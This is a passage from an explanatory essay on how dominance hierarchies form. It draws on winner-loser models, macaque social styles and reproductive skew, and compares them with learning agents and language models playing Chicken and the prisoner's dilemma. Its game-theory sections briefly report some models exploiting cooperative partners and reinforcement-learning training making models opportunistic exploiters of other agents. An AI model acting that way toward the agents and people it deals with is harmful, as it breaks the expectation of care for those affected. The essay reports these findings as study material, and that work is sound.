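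The game also leaves out the two conditions that should matter most to subordinates. The peasants could not leave, and the king did not need their help against anyone. Both conditions would be simple to add. In one version, peasants could move to a second pool with a different king, with a penalty for moving that the experimenter varies. If the primate model carries over, kings should take less when the penalty is small, provided they lose something when peasants leave. In another version, two groups would compete for the same refill, and each peasant could decide whether to contribute to its group's effort. Kings should then share more as each peasant's contribution matters more to winning.

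A third change would be to give all four agents equal rights at the start, but let any of them give up part of its harvest for a lock that keeps the others out. This would make the experiment more relevant to how despotism begins. The experimenter could vary how much harvest the lock requires and how large a patch it protects, and record which agent, if any, ends up in control.

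## How winning and losing build a hierarchy

In Borah's experiment, the rules made one agent king. But a hierarchy can also form among individuals with equal abilities and rights, because the result of one contest changes the odds of the next.

Biologists call this feedback a *winner-loser effect*, in which winning makes an animal more likely to win again and losing makes it more likely to lose again. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, reserve the term for effects that carry over to opponents the animal has not met before. For example, A's win over B has a winner-loser effect if it makes A more likely to beat C, a new opponent. If the only result is that B avoids A from then on, the two have a dominance relationship without a winner-loser effect. Such effects are common in animals, though not universal.

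Size and strength matter too, but H. G. Landau showed in 1951 that differences in ability alone do not produce hierarchies like those in nature. His models came close to natural hierarchies only when he added winner and loser effects.

In *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016) give every animal the same initial strength. An animal's chance of winning a fight is its own strength divided by the sum of both fighters' strengths. Each win multiplies its strength by a fixed factor, and each loss by a smaller one. Suppose a win adds 10% and a loss removes 10%. After one fight, the winner has a 55% chance of beating the same opponent again, and a 52% chance against a third animal that has not fought yet. After five straight wins over the same opponent, its chance of winning the next fight between them is 73%. Animals can also retreat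 from opponents that are too strong. When all of them use the best rule for retreating, the hierarchy forms quickly, and fights in which both sides are aggressive then stop.

How clear the ranks become depends on whether winner effects, loser effects or both operate, and on what the animals know about their opponents' strength. Kura and colleagues review earlier simulations by Lee Dugatkin with groups of four animals. Winner effects alone produced linear hierarchies. Loser effects alone produced a clear top animal but no clear order below it, presumably because animals that have lost avoid the fights that would settle their ranks. With both effects, only the top rank and sometimes the second were clear. But when the animals could estimate their opponents' current strength, even inaccurately, the hierarchies were linear.

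### A threshold between equality and rank

None of this explains why some groups stay equal. In 1995, Eric Bonabeau and colleagues proposed a model in which the same feedback sometimes builds a hierarchy and sometimes dies out. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, describe how it works. Agents wander over a square grid. When one tries to enter an occupied square, it fights the occupant, and the winner gets the square. Each agent i has a strength F, which starts at zero, and

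probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(Fᵢ − Fⱼ))).

The number η sets how much a difference in strength affects who wins. At η = 0, both agents are equally likely to win, and at very high values the stronger agent always wins. The winner gains one unit of strength and the loser loses one. At every time step, all strengths shrink towards zero by a fixed fraction, μ.

Experiments give some support for this fading. Cockroaches removed from a group and later returned do not immediately regain their old rank. Miyaguchi, Miki and Hamada (2020), in *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation*, cite an experiment in which fish formed a hierarchy, spent a long time apart, and often formed a different one when reunited.

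Whether ranks appear depends on how crowded the grid is. In a simplified version without space, the density ρ is the chance that an agent fights in a given step. Take an agent with a small lead F over a group whose other members are all at zero. Its chance of winning exceeds its chance of losing by about ηF/2, so fighting adds about ρηF/2 to its lead in each step, while fading removes μF. The lead grows if ρη/2 is greater than μ, which gives a critical density of

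ρ = 2μ/η.

With η = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, the critical density is 0.4. An agent with a lead of one unit wins 62% of its fights and gains about 0.245 units per fight on average. At a density of 0.2, that adds 0.05 units a step, less than the 0.1 that fading removes, so a lead gained by chance soon disappears. At 0.6, it adds 0.15, and the lead grows. The growth eventually stops because fading removes a fixed share of the lead, while a fight never adds more than one unit. The group sorts itself into ranks only above the critical density, even though its members all follow the same rules.

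The ranks that agents sort into depend partly on luck. Miyaguchi and colleagues simulated 32 agents with slight differences at the start. Some runs ended with two levels of strength and others with three, and the same settings could lead to several end states. In a later version of Bonabeau's model, both equality and hierarchy are stable above a certain density, so whether a group stays equal or unequal can depend on how it started.

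Whether a hierarchy forms also depends on how agents choose their opponents. Castellano and colleagues describe a "timid" version, in which agents move to a free square if they can and otherwise fight their weakest neighbour, and a "challenging" version, in which they seek out the strongest. In the challenging version, hierarchies appear even at low densities.

For LLM agents whose parameters stay fixed, the closest equivalent to strength is a record of past success. Suppose a scheduler gives each task to one of two competing agents and favours the one with the better record. Here η corresponds to how strongly the scheduler favours the better record, μ to how quickly old results expire, and ρ to how often agents compete for the same task. The model predicts that the advantage from an early lucky win will fade if old results expire quickly enough, and will otherwise grow and persist. This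 is still only a prediction, and the analogy is loose, but an operator could change and measure all three quantities.

### Learning how to treat each opponent

Many animals recognise their opponents, unlike Bonabeau's agents, and may learn to challenge one neighbour while avoiding another. Olof Leimar, a biologist at Stockholm University, modelled this in *The Evolution of Social Dominance through Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Individuals in his model use reinforcement learning during their lives to adjust their aggression towards other group members. Their genes, which evolve over generations, set how fast they learn, how aggressive they are at first, and how much learning about one opponent changes their behaviour towards others.

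The third trait, generalising between opponents, connects learning to winner-loser effects. When an animal generalises, beating one opponent makes it bolder towards others, not just towards the one it beat. Leimar found that evolution favours individuals that recognise one another, learn from watching others' contests, and generalise to a limited extent. The resulting winner effects were weaker than the loser effects, as in experiments with real animals.

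In a successor model, *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, a pair typically settled which of them was dominant in their first contest, and most of the injuries came early. Animals of middle rank fought the most while the hierarchy was forming, although in many cases those at the bottom accumulated the most damage. (How much they fought also depended on how much rank paid.)

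### Why learners fall into roles in Chicken

Leimar designed his model to resemble animals. In the experiment with six small neural networks described earlier, Rachum and colleagues instead tried to use the fewest assumptions that would still produce a hierarchy. They left out evolution, differences in strength and any built-in reward for rank, and kept only the game of Chicken.

Its payoffs show why learning pushes two equal agents apart. If an opponent presses with probability p, an agent earns an average of 5 − 15p by pressing and −2p by yielding. At the equilibrium described earlier, both agents press with probability 5/13. Either action then earns an average of −0.77, so neither agent has a reason to change.

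But the balance is fragile. Suppose A presses 45% of the time against B. B then averages −1.75 when it presses and −0.90 when it yields, so it learns to yield more. Once B presses only 30% of the time, A averages 0.50 when it presses and −0.60 when it yields, so it learns to press more. This is the same runaway feedback as in Bonabeau's model, but with no fading to limit it.

### Three hundred groups of six

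Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each agent trained only with members of its own group and learned to press against those it dominated and yield to the rest. As a result, the agents' aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels. For example, an agent that dominated three of the other five in its group pressed in about three-fifths of its rounds.

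The 300 groups formed 248 different hierarchies, and none appeared in more than three groups. Chance alone would produce a similar spread, since six agents can form 720 linear orders and 300 random draws from these would give about 245 different ones on average. Nothing suggests that some agents were better suited to the top.

The shape of the hierarchies, however, was far from random. Six agents have 15 relationships, each of which can go either way, so there are 32,768 possible hierarchies. Only 720 of these (2.2%) have no cycles, but 231 of the 248 hierarchies that emerged (93%) had none.

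If each pair had settled its relationship independently, almost every group would have had one, so something must link an agent's relationships with different opponents. Agents may have generalised across opponents. Each agent used a single network for all of them, so learning to press against one could make it more likely to press against others, much like a winner effect. Some networks may also have started out slightly more inclined to press and so won most of their relationships. Giving each agent separate parameters for each opponent would help to tell these explanations apart, because it would prevent generalisation but leave the initial differences in place.

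Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with mice. In both 20 groups of 12 male mice and groups of 12 agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of cycles. The researchers chose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that made the agents most similar to the mice, which weakens this evidence. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another, so the stability of the hierarchies depended partly on this setting.

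### Blurred recognition

To test whether agents needed to know whom they faced, the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's identity with a random one. They trained ten groups at each of eleven replacement rates, from 0% to 100%. When identities were more reliable, the two members of a pair differed more in how often they pressed, so their dominance relationships were stronger.

Hiding identities would not necessarily make a group equal, because the group could still split into an aggressive class and a submissive one. Suppose two of the six agents always press and four always yield. A presser averages 2 points a round and would get −0.4 if it switched to yielding. A yielder averages −0.8 and would get −1 if it switched to pressing. No agent gains by changing alone, so the arrangement is stable even though the agents cannot recognise one another. The group's average of 0.13 is better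 than −0.77 but far below the 1.5 that a full set of dominance relationships provides, because the two pressers still collide when they meet. Recognition allows a finer ranking, in which the same agent presses against some opponents and yields to others.

### Passing a hierarchy to newcomers

In the last experiment, Rachum and colleagues moved some agents from a trained group into a new one and filled the remaining places with untrained newcomers. Each newcomer took the identity number of an agent from the old group, and the experienced agents treated it as they had treated that agent. They pressed against newcomers who had the numbers of agents they had dominated, so a newcomer that pressed back usually got −10.

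Newcomers could learn their relationships with the experienced agents this way. More surprisingly, the relationships among the newcomers also matched the old hierarchy in a median of 80% of cases when there were two experienced agents and four newcomers. Nobody had shown the newcomers these relationships, and guessing would have given 50%.

Generalisation can account for most of this. Suppose one newcomer has learned to yield to an experienced agent and another has learned to press against it. If they keep those habits when they meet, the first yields to the second, which matches the old order. Habits can order two newcomers this way only if at least one experienced agent ranks between them. This is true of half the pairs of newcomers when researchers pick two experienced agents at random from a linear hierarchy. If the other half settle by chance, the expected match is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 ×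 50% = 75%, close to the observed median.

Replacing most of the agents in such a group may therefore not remove its hierarchy. The two that stay can unintentionally rebuild much of it by continuing to act as they learned to.

### What is known about other learners and language models

Rachum and colleagues presented this early result at a workshop in 2024, and it appeared in the proceedings the following year. It rests on one algorithm, one set of payoffs and small networks that could only play Chicken. No replication seems to have been published.

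The nearest comparison is a repeated game of Chicken in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), played between learning agents that could see the last two rounds. Some pairs learned fixed roles, with each agent settling on one action, while in others both agents kept mixing the two actions at similar rates.

LLM agents have yet to face an equivalent test. In Barkett's experiment with film reviews, the prompt assigned the ranks, and each trial started afresh, so one could not affect the next. When the prompt described two copies of the same model as equals, they deferred at almost the same rate, 42.5% against 44.1%. In a pilot study that described the copies' expertise without making one of them leader, the gap was only 6 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The 35-point gap appeared only when the prompt stated whose judgement should take precedence. It therefore looks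 more like obedience to an instruction than a hierarchy the models formed themselves.

The arbitrary order in which a prompt lists agents can have a similar effect. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that the agent listed first tended to defect in repeated games, while the second cooperated more. The paper suggests that models treat being named first as a sign of higher status. In Chicken, this tendency would determine which agent yields even if neither had won or lost before.

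An LLM version of the experiment would therefore have to shuffle the order of names and give each agent a record of its earlier rounds. To test for a winner effect, the experimenter could pair an agent that has just won several rounds with one it has never met, and see whether the winner presses more often than an agent with a record of losses.

### Taking turns

In the game of Chicken, two agents who take turns yielding earn as much in total as a pair with a fixed ranking, and they split it equally. Turn-taking is also stable, because in every round one agent presses and the other yields, so neither would gain by acting differently.

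To take turns, agents must know whose turn it is, either by remembering the last round or by seeing a shared signal. Rachum and colleagues' agents saw only their opponent's identity, so they could learn fixed roles or press at random, but could not alternate. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn dominance when they cannot take turns, but not which of the two they would learn if both were possible.

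Evolutionary models allow for either dominance or turn-taking. In *Dangerous games and the emergence of social structure* (2001), Philip Crowley studied memory-based strategies in a generalised hawk-dove game. Two strategies evolved, one leading to stable dominance and the other to alternation. In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* (2011), Franz, van der Post and colleagues extended this work to animals that differ in strength and can learn about an opponent's strength by fighting it.

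In the model, a single inherited number, U, determines how the result of a fight changes an animal's willingness to fight the same opponent again. Both animals are certain to fight at first. If U is 1, the winner stays certain to fight and the loser's chance of fighting drops to zero, so the winner takes every later prize unopposed and the pair is despotic. If U is −1, the winner's chance of fighting drops to zero and the loser stays certain to fight. The loser takes the next prize, the roles switch, and the two keep alternating, which makes the pair egalitarian.

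Franz and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of ten animals over 5,000 generations, with prizes worth 1 to 10 points. Evenly matched opponents lost 1 point per round of fighting. Turn-taking evolved only when the prize was worth 4 points or less, and even then some simulations ended in dominance. Each strategy does well once it is common. Turn-takers gain from meeting each other because they hardly fight after the first encounter, but they tend to lose to dominance-seekers, who persist longer in fights. As prizes grow more valuable, dominance-seekers fight even longer and turn-taking can no longer survive.

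This complicates the socioecological model, in which contests over food that a few can control lead to despotism. Where each prize is small, such food could support either a despotic or an egalitarian society. It is unclear whether wild animals take turns. Franz and colleagues knew of no study that had looked for turn-taking over food or other resources that one animal can monopolise. It would be easy to miss, since it produces the same shallow hierarchies as scramble competition and observers could tell the two apart only by the order of wins. Animals can at least learn it in the laboratory. In one experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, pairs of rats took turns sitting on a platform so that the other could eat without getting a shock.

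In the model, turn-taking is also more likely to evolve when animals have trouble telling which of them is stronger. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case, because neither is stronger. They might therefore take turns, particularly over small prizes such as the next free slot on a processor. But training differs from evolution in a simulation, so the result may not carry over.

### Do learning agents find it?

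So far, learning agents have mostly failed to take turns without help. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested groups of two to ten agents that competed for a single prize. An agent that reached the prize alone got the full reward. If some but not all of the agents arrived together, each got a small share, and if all arrived together, none got anything. The agents used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation.

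The trained agents scored worse than agents acting at random on measures that account for the order of wins. On the measure with the widest gap, the shortfall grew from 20% with two agents to 92% with ten. Judged by total rewards, the trained agents often looked fair, with scores above 0.9 out of 1, but totals ignore timing. If A takes the prize 50 times in a row and B then takes it 50 times, their totals are equal although they never took turns.

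The payoffs in Chicken suggest why alternation is hard to discover. An agent that presses slightly more often is rewarded as soon as its opponent starts to give way. An agent that starts alternating against an opponent that still presses at random earns the same −0.77 as before. Against an opponent that always yields, it gives up 5 points every other round. Neither agent benefits until both start alternating at about the same time and in opposite phases.

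Some conditions make turn-taking more likely. In related two-player games that Papadopoulos and colleagues review, some pairs of people came close to perfect alternation, and turn-taking was much more common when players could see each other moving towards a prize before committing. Artificial learners took turns in a similar setting when researchers made losses count for more than gains. Memory of earlier rounds helped less reliably. In the study with up to ten agents, those with memory fell 10% short of random play in groups of ten and 76% short in groups of five.

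## Inherited temperament in macaques and in AI models

Captive macaques keep the social style of their species even when they have as much food as they can eat. *A comparative network analysis of social style in macaques* (Sueur, Petit and colleagues, 2011) compares who groomed or sat with whom in captive groups of four species. Body contact followed kinship closely in the despotic rhesus and Japanese macaques (a median correlation of 0.70) and only loosely in the tolerant crested and Tonkean macaques (0.21). Scarce food cannot explain this difference, because every group had unlimited pellets, and luck in early contests would not keep favouring the same species. Each species must therefore pass down something that shapes its social style, through genes or upbringing.

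### Why the traits change together

Bernard Thierry's *covariation hypothesis* holds that the traits of a social style constrain one another, so a change in one brings changes in the rest. Sueur and colleagues describe how the severity of aggression could affect other traits. When attackers are likely to bite, victims do best to submit or flee, and opponents rarely make friendly contact afterward. When aggression is milder, victims can more safely hit back, so attackers become more cautious, and reconciliation is also less risky.

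Favouring relatives adds a second feedback loop. If most allies are relatives, an animal's rank depends on the strength of its family, which widens the gap between families and gives each animal more reason to rely on its own family. *A comparative study of reconciliation in rhesus and Tonkean macaques* (Demaria and Thierry, 2001) found that unrelated Tonkean females had five times the conciliatory tendency of unrelated rhesus females. Tonkean macaques reconciled with relatives and non-relatives at similar rates, while rhesus macaques reconciled with relatives at higher rates.

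If the traits constrain each other, a species' society should resemble those of related species more than its current environment would suggest. In *Identifying constraints in the evolution of primate societies*, Thierry argues that this is why ecological models predict primate societies poorly. He also suggests that changing a few key traits could switch the whole system from one state to another.

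The pattern is better supported than its explanation. Rhesus and Japanese macaques are close relatives, and so are crested and Tonkean macaques, so Sueur and colleagues were in effect comparing two branches of the family tree. Any two traits that differ between two branches will look linked, whether or not one affects the other. The pattern is also weaker in the middle of the scale. *Hierarchical Steepness, Counter‐Aggression, and Macaque Social Style Scale* found that grades 1 and 4 differed on every measure, but the grades in between varied inconsistently. Counter-attacks set grade 4 apart from all the others instead of rising step by step.

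### Impulsive monkeys

One candidate for the inherited trait is poor self-control. *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive* reports touchscreen tests of 28 rhesus macaques (grade 1), 20 long-tailed macaques (grade 2) and 18 Tonkean macaques (grade 4). In the first task, the monkeys touched a red rectangle to earn a raisin while a picture appeared in the middle of the screen. In the first session, the pictures slowed rhesus macaques by an average of 1.3 seconds and long-tailed macaques by 0.2 seconds, while Tonkean macaques were 0.3 seconds faster with the pictures than without. Twelve rhesus macaques but no Tonkean macaques also reacted visibly to photographs of unfamiliar monkeys' faces, mostly with submissive expressions.

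The other two tasks support the hypothesis less clearly. When the monkeys had to avoid touching a green circle, rhesus macaques succeeded 54% of the time by the last session, no better than chance. Long-tailed macaques succeeded 73% of the time and Tonkean macaques 67%, but only the difference between rhesus and long-tailed macaques was statistically clear. In the third task, rhesus macaques needed 106 trials to learn which of two shapes earned a raisin, compared with 58 for long-tailed and 40 for Tonkean macaques. When the experimenters reversed the rule, the species no longer differed reliably.

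With only three species, it is hard to separate the effect of tolerance from the effects of their other differences. The Tonkean macaques came from only two groups and lived in large wooded enclosures. They had also used touchscreens before, which most of the rhesus macaques had not. Self-control could also result from tolerance, if monkeys learn it by growing up among companions who seldom bite.

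Brain scans suggest that some differences between macaque species appear early. In *Toward neuroanatomical and cognitive foundations of macaque social tolerance grades*, Silvere, Lamy and colleagues (2026) measured the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, in 42 brains from 12 species. Until about 19 years of age, it was larger in grade 4 (the most tolerant) than in grade 1 (the least tolerant). It grew with age in grade 1 but tended to shrink in the tolerant grades. This gives little support to the idea that self-control is the key, because Silvere and colleagues had expected better self-control to go with a smaller amygdala, and a more demanding and less predictable social life to go with a larger one.

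### A society from one number

*An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies* (Hemelrijk, 1999) tests whether the intensity of aggression could produce all the traits of a despotic society without favouritism towards relatives. In its simulation, DomWorld, animals wander over an empty surface and turn back towards the others when they stray too far. When an animal comes close to another, it first imagines a fight and attacks only if it wins the imagined fight. After a real fight, the winner advances and the loser flees.

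Each animal has a dominance value D, which determines the odds:

probability that i beats j = Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ).

The winner's value then rises, and the loser's falls, by

StepDom × (1 − the winner's probability of winning).

A surprising result therefore changes the values more than an expected one. StepDom represents the intensity of aggression, on the assumption that a bite affects later fights more than a threat does. If two females start with a value of 8 and one wins five fights in a row, her chance of winning the sixth is 61% when StepDom is 0.8, but only 52% when it is 0.1.

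This feedback is weaker than it looks, because on average a fight does not change an animal's value. With StepDom at 0.8, for example, an animal with a 75% chance of winning gains 0.2 if it wins and loses 0.6 if it loses. Values drift apart by chance, and larger steps make them drift faster. If we ignore the animals' movements, values in a group with a StepDom of 0.1 need about 64 fights to spread as far apart as they do in one fight with a StepDom of 0.8. Fading pulls values back together in Bonabeau's model, but nothing does so here, so mild groups should also become unequal if the simulation runs for long enough.

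Hemelrijk simulated ten "fierce" groups and ten "mild" ones, each with four males and four females. StepDom was 0.8 for females and 1.0 for males in the fierce groups, and 0.1 and 0.2 in the mild ones. The two kinds of group came to differ in 13 ways. Fierce groups had steeper hierarchies and more one-sided attacks, but they fought less often, because animals that kept losing fled to the edge and met the others less. This left the dominants in the centre, although no animal preferred to be there. More females also outranked males in fierce groups, because greater differences in rank moved some females up and some males down.

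Hemelrijk (2002), in *Self-Organization and Natural Selection in the Evolution of Complex Despotic Societies*, proposes that natural selection favours fiercer animals if food becomes scarce and clumped, and that the other despotic traits follow without evolving separately. This would reconcile Thierry's emphasis on descent with the socioecological model, because food would matter when it changed how fierce the animals were, and a species could then keep its social style long after the food had changed again.

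### What the simulation assumes, and how well it fits

DomWorld assumes that animals can see each other's dominance value, that winning and losing affect later fights, and that losers flee. It leaves out food, memories of particular opponents, and kinship, so it cannot explain why despotic macaques favour their relatives.

Hemelrijk could compare six of the 13 differences with systematic findings on macaques, and all six matched. But primatologists had published those findings before she built the model, so the matches are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be.

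*Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model* (Puga-Gonzalez, Hildenbrandt and Hemelrijk, 2009) describes a later version with grooming, in which an animal that expects to lose a fight may groom its opponent instead, especially if it is anxious. Former opponents then groomed each other sooner after fights than at other times, although no animal remembered the fight. The conciliatory tendency was 7–17% in fierce groups and 16–22% in mild ones. The range for fierce groups is close to the 7–18% found in real despotic macaques, but the researchers had adjusted the model to match that range. Real tolerant macaques score 20–50%, well above most of the mild groups.

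The researchers also switched off the winner-loser effect and gave the simulated animals fixed dominance values from earlier runs. Nearly all the differences remained, so in this version the unequal values matter more than how they arose. Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues list 13 predicted differences between despotic and tolerant species but found field data for only four.

The closest test against real groups used hens. In *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) raised StepDom until the hierarchies in simulated groups of four were as linear as those in 14 real groups. The model then also reproduced much of how the hens' hierarchies had developed. It resembled the real groups much less when either the winner-loser effect or the animals' positions in space were removed. But matching a spatial pattern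 doesn't show that a model has the right rules. According to *The EMO-Model*, other rules for how animals move and watch each other produce a similar arrangement, and real primates avoid aggressors before a fight begins.

DomWorld therefore shows that one inherited change could produce much of a despotic society, but not that it did so in macaques. For AI agents, the closest equivalent of StepDom is how much one result changes later behaviour. But bigger changes do not necessarily produce a firmer hierarchy. When Rachum and colleagues raised their networks' learning rate in preliminary runs, agents began to move between ranks.

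### Do language models have a lineage?

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, which is called *pretraining*, and then train it further by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. Every copy of the finished model starts with the same dispositions, so a model might resemble a species, and a developer's successive models might resemble a lineage. If so, models from one developer should behave similarly in the same game, and particular traits should occur together.

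The broadest comparison only partly supports the first prediction. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability.

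These averages are not entirely comparable. Nine of the larger models played only against fixed programs, while the other 16 also played against each other. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its two small ones, but the two sets had faced different opponents. It is safer to compare how models responded to a partner's last move:

| Model | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Cooperated after partner defected |
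|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The large differences between models remain. Claude Opus 4.6 shared with partners that shared and retaliated against those that did not, rather like a Tonkean macaque. GPT-5 Nano exploited partners whatever they did. Only Llama 3.3 70B became more cooperative after a partner had exploited it, the closest behavior here to submission.

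The models' traits also do not clearly vary together. More cooperative models tended to be more trusting, but Affonso concludes that they did not demand less when bargaining. The evidence on bargaining is mixed, though, because Anthropic's models did demand less than OpenAI's newest ones. The tests included Chicken, the game most like a dominance contest, but the main results combine it with other games of risk. On that combined measure, 20 of the 25 models took very few risks, so models that differ greatly in cooperation may differ much less in how readily they press an opponent.

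### Training or prompting?

A disposition that comes from training should persist when the prompt changes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* gave models explicit personalities and found that each kept some biases of its own. But in a cooperative scenario, GPT-4o cooperated much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved similarly in both. The kings in Borah's study also differed from model to model, even without the royal titles. In Barkett's study, however, the prompt alone made one of two identical copies defer more than the other. Affonso planned to vary personalities and framing but did not do so at scale, so some of the differences between developers' models could depend on the wording of the games.

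Some default behaviors in AI models barely change with circumstances. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players contribute towards a shared target and risk a collective loss if they miss it. Most models contributed about their fair share at every level of risk, even zero. When asked separately which choice was better, several models correctly changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game.

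Other behaviour is too unstable to call a temperament. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama-4-Scout, when it answered without written reasoning, always cooperated in one of four games, however much of the history it could see. In another, it cooperated 100% of the time when it saw no history, 0.2% when it saw one earlier round and 99.3% when it saw three. Testing it at only one of these settings could have made it seem either consistently cooperative or consistently uncooperative.

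To separate the effects of training from those of prompts, researchers would need to give every model the same set of personas, wordings and histories. Differences between models that held up across all the prompts would then point to training, and changes within one model would point to prompts. Mixing different models in the same group would also help. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* points out that in a group of identical copies, agents that respond to the stakes can produce the same pattern of play as agents that follow a fixed rule.

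### A temperament that developers can rewrite

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from training the same model in different ways. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models that began with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic after standard reinforcement learning in two-player games, and could exploit even more advanced models. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes into account how an opponent will learn, earned more together and still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. Pretraining thus gave the models a starting disposition, but later training could shift it toward opportunism or cooperation.

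Training aimed at other skills may have similar side effects. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared models in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can enforce norms. Models built for step-by-step reasoning contributed less than conventional ones. Because the paper compared different models rather than one model before and after training, other differences between them could partly explain the result.

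Unlike closely related macaque species, AI models from the same developer can differ greatly in how much they cooperate. The macaque species have been diverging for roughly six to eight million years, and close relatives still have similar societies. In Affonso's tests, which gave 16 models the same opponents, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations. A young macaque also inherits its parents' genes, whereas a new model may share little with its predecessor except a name and some training methods.

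An operator who replaces a model with a new version may change the temperament of every agent in a group at once. Tests of the old version are a poor guide to how the new one will treat weaker agents, so the operator needs to repeat them after each update, with the prompts and mix of agents planned for the group.

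## How much rank pays: reproductive skew and training rewards

A fierce temperament is risky because fights can injure the winner as well as the loser. Natural selection favours it only if high rank brings enough extra offspring to outweigh this risk. *Reproductive skew* is how unequally the members of a group divide reproduction. It is zero if all members have the same number of young and highest if one member has them all.

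Even a dominant that could win every fight may have a reason to let its subordinates have a share. In 1983, the biologist Sandra Vehrencamp modelled how much a dominant can take before its subordinates do better by leaving. According to Summers's *The evolutionary ecology of despotism*, the model assumes that each group has one dominant, that it loses nothing by dominating, and that a subordinate can escape exploitation only by leaving to breed alone.

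Suppose two unrelated animals raise 10 young together, while alone the dominant would raise 5 and the subordinate 2. The subordinate should leave if its share falls below 2, so the dominant can take at most 8, which is still more than the 5 it would have alone. If breeding sites are so scarce that a lone subordinate expects only half an offspring, the dominant can take 9.5. But if the dominant could raise 9 alone, it would have no reason to concede 2 to keep the subordinate. A subordinate is therefore protected only if it could breed elsewhere and the dominant does better with it than without it. Kinship weakens this protection. In the first example, a full sibling would stay even if it had no young of its own, because it shares genes with the dominant's young.

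Later versions of the theory distinguish two kinds of concession a dominant makes to a subordinate. The *staying incentive* is meant to stop the subordinate from leaving, and the *peace incentive* is meant to avoid a fight for the top position. The peace incentive should grow with the subordinate's fighting ability. Summers also reports Rufus Johnstone's objection that some dominants cannot control how much their subordinates breed. In those cases, a subordinate's share may be whatever the dominant failed to prevent rather than a concession.

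In Chicken, where the dominant gets 5 points and the subordinate gets −2, the leaving threshold depends on what the subordinate would get by sitting out. If it would get 0, the dominant would have to give it 2 of its 5 points to keep it playing. If it would lose 2 or more points, the dominant could keep all 5.

Agents in training usually cannot quit, but a training algorithm can divide rewards as if they could. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with the *nucleolus*, a concept from cooperative game theory. The nucleolus compares what every possible subgroup could earn alone with what its members receive, and is the division that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. For the unrelated pair above, it gives the dominant 6.5 and the subordinate 3.5, so each gets 1.5 more than it could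 earn alone, whereas in Vehrencamp's model the dominant keeps the entire surplus. In a pursuit game and the video game StarCraft, agents trained with the paper's method learned faster and won more often than agents trained with four other methods, especially on the hardest maps.

### Higher stakes, more fighting

In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, Olof Leimar and Redouan Bshary modelled the cost of becoming dominant, which Vehrencamp had left out. They simulated 2,000 groups of eight animals, and each group had 16 offspring to divide. Either 20%, 50% or 100% of the reproduction was contested, meaning that it depended on rank, and the survivors shared the rest equally. They combined each of these percentages with four ways of dividing the contested part, from a steady increase with rank to winner-takes-all, which made 12 cases.

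If all the animals survive and the top animal takes all of a contested 20%, it has 4.8 offspring and each of the others has 1.6. If everything is contested, the top animal has 16 and the others have none. Damage from each round of fighting reduced an animal's fighting ability and its chance of surviving to breed. As in Leimar's earlier model, the animals' aggressiveness and ways of learning evolved.

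The animals evolved to fight more, and suffered more damage, when more of the reproduction was contested and when the top ranks got more of it. Winning then brought more offspring, so animals that gave up early missed out on more offspring than they gained by avoiding injury.

A similar effect occurs in Chicken when two agents have not yet settled who yields. If pressing against a yielding opponent earns V points and the other payoffs stay the same, each agent presses with probability V/(V + 8) at the symmetric equilibrium. They collide in 4% of rounds when V is 2, in 15% when it is 5 and in 31% when it is 10. The collisions stop once one agent reliably yields, regardless of V.

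Skew also changed which animals were harmed most. When all reproduction was contested and each animal's share rose steadily with rank, the lowest-ranking animals suffered more damage than the highest, partly because damage made weak animals weaker. But when only 20% of reproduction was contested and the winner took all of it, low-ranking animals gave up early and fought less than those at the top. They were unlikely to win the extra offspring, and dying would lose them their share of the uncontested 80%. Leimar and Bshary call this "opting out". In simulated tests against new opponents of equal strength, these animals also showed some of the strongest loser effects. Giving up more readily after a defeat may therefore be a good strategy for a weak animal that can reproduce without winning.

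The ranks below the top also became less orderly under winner-takes-all, because second place brought no more reward than eighth. The correlation between rank and fighting ability was 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 in the other cases. Without either of the two costs of fighting, no hierarchy formed, since no animal had a reason to submit.

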